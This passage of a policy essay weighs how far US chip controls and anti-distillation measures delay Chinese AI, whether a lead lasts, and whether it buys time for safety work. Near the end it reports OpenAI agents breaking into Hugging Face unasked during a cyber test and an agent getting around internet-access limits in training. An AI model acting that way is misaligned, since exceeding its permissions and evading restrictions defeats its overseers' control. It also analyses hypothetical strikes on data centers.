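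Washington and the AI companies acted against the second and third leaks in late 2026. The November rule on overseas data centers gives some operators who already serve Chinese customers until February 17, 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, reports that Nvidia has told its partners to stop delivering servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for chips in an Indonesian data center. But Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe, and it has reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta now that OpenAI's and Anthropic's are harder to distill.

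The two crackdowns affect different stages of model development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation hurts post-training, when developers refine a finished model for particular tasks, so it slows smaller updates first. Losing rented chips hurts pretraining, which builds a model's basic abilities and uses far more compute, so it should mostly delay the next flagship models.

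### How much of the lag do the controls cause?

One way to estimate the delay is to compare computing power. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years. If each doubling adds the same amount of time, a sixteenfold advantage should give a lead of 14 to 29 months. China's measured lag is only four to eight months. Either this method overstates the lead that compute gives, or Chinese developers make up much of the difference by copying others' work, renting compute and using it more efficiently.

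If compute explains all of a 6.5-month lag, each of the four doublings in the sixteenfold American compute advantage adds about 1.6 months. The controls' share depends on how large the advantage would have been without them. They account for one doubling, or 1.6 months, if the United States would have had eight times China's compute anyway, and for three doublings, or nearly five months, if it would have had only twice as much.

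Spending gives some idea of which is closer. Phenomenal World reports that four American companies were spending $320 billion in 2025, while expected AI spending in the whole of China was $98 billion. If compute had been proportional to spending, the American advantage would have been a little over threefold, and the controls would account for just under four months of the lag. This estimate is very rough. Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips, which would make the controls' share larger. The American figure covers only four companies, and including the others would make that share smaller.

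Stockpiles can hide the effect of a control for years, because the chips a company already owns keep working. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and which the US government barred in 2023. If that is right, V3 and its successor R1 mainly show what good engineers could do with chips the controls had let through, though many people took the models as proof that the controls had failed.

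Developers' accounts of shortages are more direct evidence. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the interval between its major releases to lengthen from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally arrive around January 2027. The same person now expects it around mid-2027, a delay of about half a year from one measure at one company.

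Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has also slipped, from November 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. This case is harder to interpret, because one source blamed safeguards against distillation for part of the trouble and the new chip rule for the expected further delay. AI developers also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons, and export controls are a convenient excuse. All these sources are anonymous, and the Moonshot figure is a forecast that assumes a complete cutoff.

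The effect on China as a whole should be smaller than the effect on Moonshot, because the national lag depends on whichever Chinese model is best. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centers, while other developers mix Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. If Moonshot falls behind, one of the others may take its place. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, two or three months longer than 80,000 Hours found.

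This evidence suggests that the controls have delayed China by a few months so far, and that closing the remaining leaks might add a few more. If Chinese companies would have matched American spending without the controls, the estimate should be higher. It might even exceed the whole measured lag, since China might otherwise have been ahead.

### Net delay and Chinese chips

These estimates still combine the delay a control causes with the rival's efforts to reduce it. The net delay is what remains after subtracting the time those efforts save. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chip control would delay a developer by 10 months if the developer did not respond. Pooling chips with other companies saves 3 months, new algorithms that need less compute save 2, and government money for Chinese chips saves 1. The net delay is 10 − 3 − 2 − 1 = 4 months.

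The subtraction should include only responses that the measure caused. If the developer would have found half of those algorithms anyway because compute is expensive everywhere, only the other half counts, which saves 1 month and leaves a net delay of 5. The same test applies to the common claim that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient. Z.ai says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. A chip shortage gives a company a strong reason to look for such designs, but a price war does too.

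Critics of the controls make the broader claim that the United States, by cutting China off, has pushed it to build a chip industry it would not otherwise have had. Phenomenal World argues that the Biden-era limits are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. It also argues that DeepSeek either succeeded without American chips or obtained them illegally, and that in both cases the controls aren't stopping China. That is a good argument against relying on the controls to stop China, but it doesn't show that they fail to delay it, since a company that has to smuggle chips or redesign its software may well reach the same point later than one that can buy chips freely.

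The claim that the chip controls spurred Chinese self-sufficiency is partly right, but by Phenomenal World's own account, China was moving aggressively towards self-sufficiency soon after 2017, years before the controls. Part of the investment would have happened without them, so it doesn't reduce the net delay. Beijing's decision to turn away Nvidia chips in 2025 also suggests that it wants a domestic industry badly enough to accept a shortage in the meantime.

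The length of the delay also depends heavily on what a control covers. A ban on selling finished chips gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market, while a ban on selling chipmaking equipment makes it harder for them to supply that market. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie, in the CNAS collection, favor both bans but regard equipment controls as more lasting, because they limit what China can produce for years to come. Selling chips while restricting equipment would do the most to slow Chinese self-sufficiency, but it would also shorten the current lag in AI models.

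Chinese chipmakers have made progress but have not caught up. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors, so Chinese hardware is now at least a candidate for training large models. But Triolo says the industry still struggles to supply enough training capacity. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out if domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make in quantity, so more processors would not be enough without more memory.

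Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, but it is also looking for Nvidia chips in Europe, which suggests that it can't get what it needs in China.

### What would happen if China or the United States lost most of its compute?

The chip controls restrict compute but have never taken away most of it. A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how far a much more drastic measure, bombing data centers and chip factories, would set back an AI program. The results are a rough guide to how much losing compute can delay a program, but they are not a forecast for export controls or covert sabotage, because the model assumes an open attack.

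The model estimates the delay by comparing when a country would reach a target level of effective compute with and without the loss of some of its compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so it doubles if a new algorithm needs half as many calculations for the same result. The targets correspond to an AI that surpasses human AI researchers and to superintelligence. The growth of the world's compute comes from a published forecast. Epoch's data on large data centers are too sparse for China, so China's share comes from separate estimates of chip supply and demand. It starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, assuming the United States partly closes off imports, smuggling and remote access. Software improves faster when a country has more compute, because researchers can run more experiments.

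The attacks come in three sizes:

- **Minimal strikes** hit either the largest data centers or the supply chain. Destroying 50 to 90 percent of existing compute has little effect, because so much more is on the way. Suppose a country has 100 units and expects 200 more within a year. If it loses 90 of them, it still has 210 a year later instead of 300. Hitting the few factories that make and package advanced chips gives a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early, before the country has installed the chips it needs.
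- **Medium strikes** hit both. The longest delay is not much longer than before, but the attack remains useful later, because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones.
- **Maximal strikes** destroy 90 percent of compute at the start and then 90 percent of whatever the country adds each month. These work much better, because each further loss hurts more as a country gets close to having nothing.

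Overall, the delay is about one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is no more than three years in any scenario. Hitting both the data centers and the supply chain would mean destroying several dozen sites, many of them in a country with nuclear weapons.

Pooling can undo much of this. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of the surviving compute to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike. As a hypothetical example, if the leading company had 20 percent of the country's compute and an attack destroys 70 percent of the total, the company gets nine-tenths of the remainder, or 27 percent of the original total, which is more than it had before. If the attack destroys 90 percent, the company gets only 9 percent and is worse off. Some of the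 weaker attacks on the supply chain therefore speed up the program they were meant to delay, at least if they frighten the government into pooling compute it would otherwise have left alone.

The model may also underestimate the delay, because it assumes that the victim keeps building data centers on the original schedule, with the government paying if private investors become unwilling to invest. A country that hesitated to keep building would take longer to recover.

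The assumptions about software probably matter most. If a campaign like the maximal one holds a country at a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have, the delay depends on how fast its effective compute still grows. At tenfold a year, the country reaches the old target a year late; at threefold, about two years late; and at a hundredfold, only six months late. In the model, AI speeds up AI research, so growth is very fast near the end, which is one reason late attacks achieve so little. If that acceleration is weaker than the model assumes, delays would be longer.

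Two other assumptions could bias the model's estimate of the delay in opposite directions. The model treats an algorithmic improvement as equally useful at every scale. If some improvements help only in very large training runs, a country short of chips benefits less from them and the delay is longer. The model also ties a country's software progress to its own compute, but China can learn from American research and models as well as from its own experiments, so its delay could be shorter. The United States has fewer people to copy from, so losing the same fraction of its compute might set it back further.

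For measures short of war, probably the most useful finding is that cutting off future chips, as export controls do, causes more delay than destroying existing ones, as most sabotage does, provided the cutoff comes early. Controls are also less likely than an air raid to make a government seize its companies' chips. But some chips get past the controls, which have never come close to removing 90 percent of China's supply, so the delay they cause would fall well short of the upper end of the one-to-five-year range.

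The same arithmetic suggests that even a perfectly enforced control may impose only a limited delay. If the control holds China at a fixed fraction of American compute, and effective compute grows equally fast in both countries, the lag settles at a fixed number of months. It keeps growing only if that fraction keeps falling. The two estimates of the American advantage used above, tenfold in late 2025 and sixteenfold a year later, suggest that the fraction may be falling, but they come from different sources and may not count the same chips.

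## Can a delay become a lasting lead?

A delay of a few months matters little unless the leader's AI can do something important in that time that the rival's cannot. The delay becomes a lasting lead only if something keeps the rival from catching up later. Both conditions depend mainly on how fast AI improves.

### How months become capability

If a measure of ability doubles every T months and the rival is L months behind, the leader's score is 2^(L/T) times the rival's. The measure people most often use this way comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. That length has lately doubled roughly every four months, down from every seven, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

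The table shows the leader's advantage when the rival lags by 7 months and when a further 6-month delay extends the lag to 13. Both lags are illustrative, though the shorter one is close to recent estimates for China.

| Lag | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| 13 months | 9.5 times | 3.6 times |

Suppose the leader's models can manage 16-hour tasks. At the faster rate, the extra delay reduces the length of the tasks the rival's models can manage from almost 5 hours to under 2. At the slower rate, it reduces the length only from 8 hours to about 4.5.

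The four-month figure is hard to check for the newest models. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached "at least" 16 hours by the spring of 2026. The ratio also depends on the choice of scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rises at a fairly constant rate of about 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points. Neither number measures how much more useful the leader's models are.

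The extra six months in the table are a one-off setback. If a measure instead holds the rival to 80 percent of the leader's pace, the rival makes 9.6 months of progress in a year and its lag grows by 2.4 months. A lag of 7 months would reach 13 in two and a half years and 19 in five. At 19 months, the leader's ability would be about 27 times the rival's if ability doubles every four months. But such a slowdown is hard to sustain, because a chip control that holds China to a fixed share of American compute eventually stops adding to the lag.

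### If progress levels off or stays steady

If progress levels off, the rival catches up. A leader that reaches a plateau in January 2028 with a rival 13 months behind keeps its advantage only until February 2029. Anthropic mentions several ways progress could level off, including that more compute and data might not produce good research judgment, or that the world might run short of chips and electricity. The company thinks a plateau is unlikely because none of its measures has yet begun to flatten. If chips ran short, China might get stuck at a lower level because it has fewer of them.

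Some leaderboards make the best models look nearly equal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. If the scores work like chess ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58 percent of the time. But ordinary users may not ask questions hard enough to separate strong models, so this is weak evidence that AI is leveling off. The gap between open-weight and closed models on the same leaderboard widened from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent in March 2026.

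If progress stays steady, the rival gets every new capability 13 months late, and the ratio between the two stays the same indefinitely. This lead is lasting but modest, and its main use may be defensive. In the first weeks of an Anthropic project to find flaws in important software, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious ones. A country that gets such a model a year before its rivals can use that year to repair its systems, although Anthropic says patching has already become the bottleneck.

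### If AI speeds up AI research

In the third case, AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI, and progress accelerates. The capability gap can then widen even if the lag in months stays the same. With a seven-month lag, the leader is 3.4 times ahead when capability doubles every four months, 11 times ahead when it doubles every two, and 128 times ahead when it doubles every month. But the rival is on the same path, seven months behind, so if the acceleration ends, the gap closes again. The lead lasts only if the leader uses it in the meantime or the rival is on a slower path.

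Anthropic has published detailed evidence that AI is already speeding up its research. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. The company also gives each new model a small AI training program and asks it to make the program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

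The evidence on research judgment is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the company's best model of November 2025. This suggests that Claude's judgment is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers', since Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly. In another experiment, Claude agents did far better than two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

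More capable models help researchers find better algorithms, which lead to still more capable models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks whether this feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress with no extra researchers or chips, given that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled every year, which suggests that effort must double each time efficiency doubles just to keep progress from slowing.

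A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. The feedback therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points make AI research about twice as productive, a gain of roughly 15 percent per point. Claude gained 16 points between February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent, and Opus 4.8. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency makes research only about one and a half times as productive, so the acceleration fades unless companies keep adding people and chips.

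Even 9 percent may be too high. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower than fourfold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Faster coding also helps less if experiments still take as long to run.

On the other hand, an average can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average is still 9 percent per point, but the recent figure is 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in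 six months. This is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful, but it measures how much compute the agents use rather than how much they raise productivity, and the share may still be small if it started out tiny.

Forecasts do not settle the question. In a survey that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast addresses a different question, because such a system could exist without tripling the rate of progress.

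The feedback could also cross the threshold and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI improves one until it needs almost no compute, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling until somebody improves the other. AI may improve some parts of the work much more than others, particularly parts where it can check its results quickly. Research also needs chips for experiments, and more data centers may be hard to build. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

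A compute bottleneck would slow the leader, but it might make the lead last longer. If faster research needs more chips, the country with more chips accelerates more, and its rival falls further behind in months as well as in capability. The leader can also use the revenue from better models to buy more compute, which a rival under chip controls can't do as easily. This is probably the best argument that chip controls could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, though it is weaker if the rival can easily copy the leader's models and methods.

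### Would a lead in capability become power?

Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American strategy of speeding up at home while denying chips to China rests on the belief that the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage. Graylin thinks this belief needs closer examination. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a cautious version of the belief in a January 2025 essay supporting export controls. He thought it possible, but not certain, that a temporary American lead could become durable, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

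Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, has argued that one country might outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anyone. If all economies grow at the same steady rate, their shares of world output stay the same. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the largest economy's share rises. Suppose one economy has 20 units of output and grows 20 percent in a year, while another has 10 units and grows 10 percent. If each country's growth rate keeps rising in proportion to its output, the first goes from twice the size of the second to about 2.4 times its size after two years. The argument depends on growth coming mostly from a country's own output and technology. If ideas and machines spread quickly between countries, the smaller economy speeds up too.

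James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even huge economic growth would let a country coerce a nuclear-armed rival. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the country, so the size of armies and economies mattered enormously. A nuclear state can destroy cities without winning a battle. The United States still cannot safely invade North Korea, which has less than a tenth of America's population and a tiny economy.

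To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons, and destroy them almost simultaneously. If it required 1,000 independent steps, and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working, the attack would have about a 37 percent chance of success. These numbers are hypothetical. Fearon argues that nobody could find out the real ones, because nobody can rehearse such an attack realistically. Even a superintelligent adviser would lack the data for a trustworthy estimate.

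A nearly perfect defense seems harder still. The rival could add decoys, build missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small nuclear bombs into the leading country's territory in advance. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. He isn't sure what could be done if AGI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders.

He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The country that cares more about the issue can outbid one that is richer and better armed. This seems a strong argument against expecting an American lead in AI to give Washington control over Beijing, or the reverse.

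Fearon's argument is less reassuring about smaller aims and short periods. He accepts that whoever first uses AI to improve conventional weapons might seize marginal territory, and he mentions a Chinese attempt to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also allows that one side might briefly gain a great deal if it could secure its own networks while shutting down its opponent's military communications. The countermeasures he describes take time to build, so a sudden lead is more dangerous than one the rival has expected for years.

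Countries also compete for wealth and influence, which nuclear weapons do little to protect. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report on AGI, describes five ways in which it could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the information that people around the world receive
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended, or a loss of human control
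- the political effects that follow

Leading could weaken a country, because it would be the first to risk losing control of AGI and the first to deal with the social disruption. Stokes wants governments to prepare to cushion that disruption. He also warns that AGI's arrival may be gradual or hard to observe. A government might then use up much of its lead before it knew it had one.

Stokes advises the United States to be ready to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. If that plan is realistic for the United States, it is presumably realistic for China too, so a monopoly on AGI might not last long in either country.

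### Inventing AI and putting it to use

Deploying AI quickly may matter more than inventing it quickly. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" militarily because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official it interviewed, says that once models are "good enough", the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster and has better access to operational data. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so they are of little use to troops whose connection an enemy has cut.

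Suppose the leader needs 36 months to bring a new model into military service, while the rival gets an equally good model 7 months later but needs only 24. The rival then fields its model at month 31, 5 months before the leader. If the leader delays the rival by another 6 months, the rival fields its model at month 37, 1 month after the leader. Delaying the rival can therefore still help a leader that adopts slowly, though the leader also has good reason to speed up its own adoption.

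It is not clear whether the United States or China adopts AI better. Ding argues in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that people pay too much attention to who makes new discoveries and too little to how well a country can spread them through its economy. He thinks China is weak at this, partly because of regulatory obstacles and its limited adoption of earlier information technologies. But the United States ranks only 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28 percent, while Singapore is at 61 percent, according to Stanford figures in The Cipher Brief. An interview published by Harvard's Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia suggests that the decisive contest may be to spread AI through productive activity faster, and that the United States still has time to take that contest seriously.

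It is too simple to say that America is chasing AGI while China puts ordinary AI to work. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that the two countries do differ in direction, but argues that this contrast obscures questions such as how well each can spread and finance the technology. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) goes further and argues that Beijing is pursuing AGI and broad adoption together.

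The adoption argument is also weakest when a lead would matter most, which is when AI speeds up AI research. An AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately, without waiting for the army or the rest of the economy to adopt it. In that case, the leader may be several generations of models ahead by the time its rival has put the first one to good use. Fearon expects that turning those models into factories and weapons would still take time, because physics, engineering and human organizations would slow the work down however good the ideas are.

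### What would a leader do with a year?

Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year before China. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks supporters of racing what they would do next. Demonstrating AGI would show every other government that it is possible, and China would probably begin a crash program. It could copy or steal much of the method, so the lead might be shorter than it looked.

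Gwern lists some things the United States could do with the year, including hacking Chinese AI programs as heavily as possible without starting a nuclear war. This option comes closest to making a temporary advantage last, because it would use the lead to renew the delay. The attackers would have far better tools than the makers of Stuxnet did, but China could still retaliate, rebuild and disconnect its important systems.

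The United States could also ask the United Nations to ban rival AGI projects and approve air strikes on China. China would veto this in the Security Council, and strikes without approval would still be an attack on a nuclear power. Alternatively, the United States could share or license the technology in exchange for promises from China, but this would give up much of the US lead.

The leading country could also use the year to grow very fast, which Gwern imagines as 10 percent or more. If the American economy grew by 10 percent while China's grew by 5, it would end the year less than 5 percent larger relative to China's than it began, which is hardly decisive. Davidson's argument would matter only if growth were many times faster or lasted much longer. The leader could instead use the year to make AI safer, if its government and companies were willing to slow down.

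Gwern also doubts that the people now making such plans would make the decision. A government with AGI might well put off the hard choice and settle for something easier. He doesn't accept that the leader could just ask its AGIs for a solution either, since they might only recommend a plan the government had already refused to carry out. This may be too pessimistic, because an AGI might find ways to make an existing option easier to carry out, for example by designing inspections that both countries could accept. But nobody can know that before AGI exists, so the possibility is a poor reason to count on the year being useful.

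## Does delaying a rival buy time for safety work?

Delaying a rival gives the leader more time for safety work only if the leader responds to its longer lead by slowing down. If chip controls set China back by six months and American companies keep their pace, those companies will reach each dangerous capability on the same date as before, with the same amount of safety work done.

Delaying a rival gives the leader more time for safety work only if the leader is willing to slow down. It might postpone a step to test a model for longer, for example, and let the rival come closer. Suppose the lead is 7 months, which is near recent estimates for the United States over China. If the leader keeps 3 months in reserve, because nobody can measure a lead exactly and the rival might speed up, it can spend 4 months on safety work. If a new measure then delays the rival by another 6 months, the leader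 can spend 10. But if it puts only a quarter of the added time into safety, it spends 5.5 months on safety work and uses the other 4.5 to stay further ahead.

### How fast a slowdown uses up a lead

This arithmetic assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China's pace does. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who keeps up with less effort by riding close behind another. They distill American models, buy datasets at lower prices a few months after American companies have used them, and adopt methods that others have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind without these advantages. When the leader slows down, a follower has less to copy and slows down too.

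How much a rival relies on copying affects which measures give the most time for safety work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a Chinese company copies American companies and would slow to half its pace if they paused. Each month of pause would then shrink the American lead by half a month. If American companies block all copying, their lead grows from 7 months to 13, but the rival no longer slows when they pause, so each month of pause shrinks the lead by a full month. A chip control that added the same 6 months without blocking copying would give more time, because each month of pause would still shrink the lead by only half a month.

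| | Lead | Left to spend, with 3 months in reserve | Cost of a month's standstill | Longest standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 7 months | 4 months | 0.5 months | 8 months |
| Copying blocked | 13 months | 10 months | 1 month | 10 months |
| Chip control only | 13 months | 10 months | 0.5 months | 20 months |

The first and last rows are probably too generous, because Chinese companies could keep learning for months from models already released. Still, blocking copying may add much less time for safety work than it adds to the lead.

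Slowing down can also mean moving chips from building stronger models to studying existing ones. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so shifting half of American compute this way would shorten the American lead by a little over three months, or about half that if Chinese companies recover half the difference by copying.

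Some safety measures cost very little. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the testing and disclosure rules then under discussion would cost about 1 percent of training costs, with perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these measures would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as the essay estimates, they would shorten the lead by three to six days, which is too little to require delaying China. A longer lead matters for measures that take much longer, such as postponing a very large training run until next year.

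### When a larger gap makes a race safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

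Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader's exceeds the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so it prefers to cut safety and win if Δ is smaller than s × e. The leader can therefore raise its safety only as far as Δ/e before the second team prefers to overtake it. Once Δ is as large as e, the leader can take every precaution.

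With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Widening the gap to 0.3 cuts that chance to 40 percent. But if the measure that widens the gap also raises enmity to 0.75, the chance of disaster stays at 60 percent.

The model supports the case for delay, but only because it assumes that the leader will use its lead for safety work. In the model, the teams care about winning and avoiding disaster, and the race ends when the first AI is built, so safety is the only use for a lead. Real leaders can instead use a lead for profit or military advantage, or to get further ahead.

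In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) look more closely at the laggard. In their model, two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, passing through three levels of knowledge at random intervals. In each period, a state can wait or deploy some version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely both to win a decisive advantage and to cause a disaster. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. A disaster lowers each side's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

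Suppose, to simplify, that the laggard is sure to lose if it waits, but that deploying its inferior technology now gives it a 19 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster.

- If losing costs 0.6, gambling has an expected cost of 0.11 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.53. That is less than 0.6, so the laggard gambles.
- If the two sides are less hostile and losing costs 0.3, gambling costs 0.32, and the laggard waits.
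- If losing costs 0.6 but the laggard is so far behind that its chance of winning is only 4 percent, gambling costs 0.62, and again it waits.

The full model has the same pattern. A gap is safer than a close race if the laggard has little chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing. It is more dangerous if the laggard is both hostile and fairly capable, because such a laggard takes more risks while behind than it would if it caught up. The leader may also take more risks, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

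A modest delay could therefore be worse than no delay or a very long one, if it leaves a hostile rival behind but still hopeful of catching up. Nobody knows how many months of delay would have that effect on China. A state also has to know where it stands before it will give up. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that a state which learns it is far behind may concede, while one that overestimates its rival may put too much into speed and too little into safety.

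*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the worry about laggards. People who fell behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done, so a reckless leader may lead a rival to be reckless too. But people playing a game risk much less than governments do, and they have no advisers, laws or voters to restrain them.

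### Have leaders spent their leads on safety?

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new rules, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This is fairly good evidence that a lead makes a pause easier, since a leading developer treats it as a condition, but it doesn't show that a company with a lead will actually pause.

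The companies did pause that summer, but for a different reason. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI later stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

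These pauses show that companies will stop when something goes visibly wrong, and that the lead they already have is long enough to let them. The summer pauses used up weeks of a lead of many months. It is hard to find a case where a company slowed down just because it was comfortably ahead.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a deliberate slowdown that September. He wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company with employee-level access, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and eventually some coordination with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but more slowly. He thinks spending "an extra year or two" on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

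That is more time than the American lead can supply. If the United States leads by 7 months and keeps 3 in reserve, it can slow down for 4 months, provided China keeps its pace. Another 6 months of lead would raise that to 10, still short of a year. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation. He therefore wants to delay China partly so that American companies can slow down without being overtaken. Reaching the longer figure would probably require China to slow down as well, though Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects it to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

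The US government controls most of the measures that delay China, and President Trump has shown little interest in using the delay for safety work. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the proposed slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* says he called the whole thing a conspiracy. The companies that say they want to slow down can restrict access to their own models, but they can't write export controls. Unless the government changes its mind, it will probably use the delay to extend the US lead, and any time for safety work will depend on what the companies do voluntarily.

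### Competition among American companies

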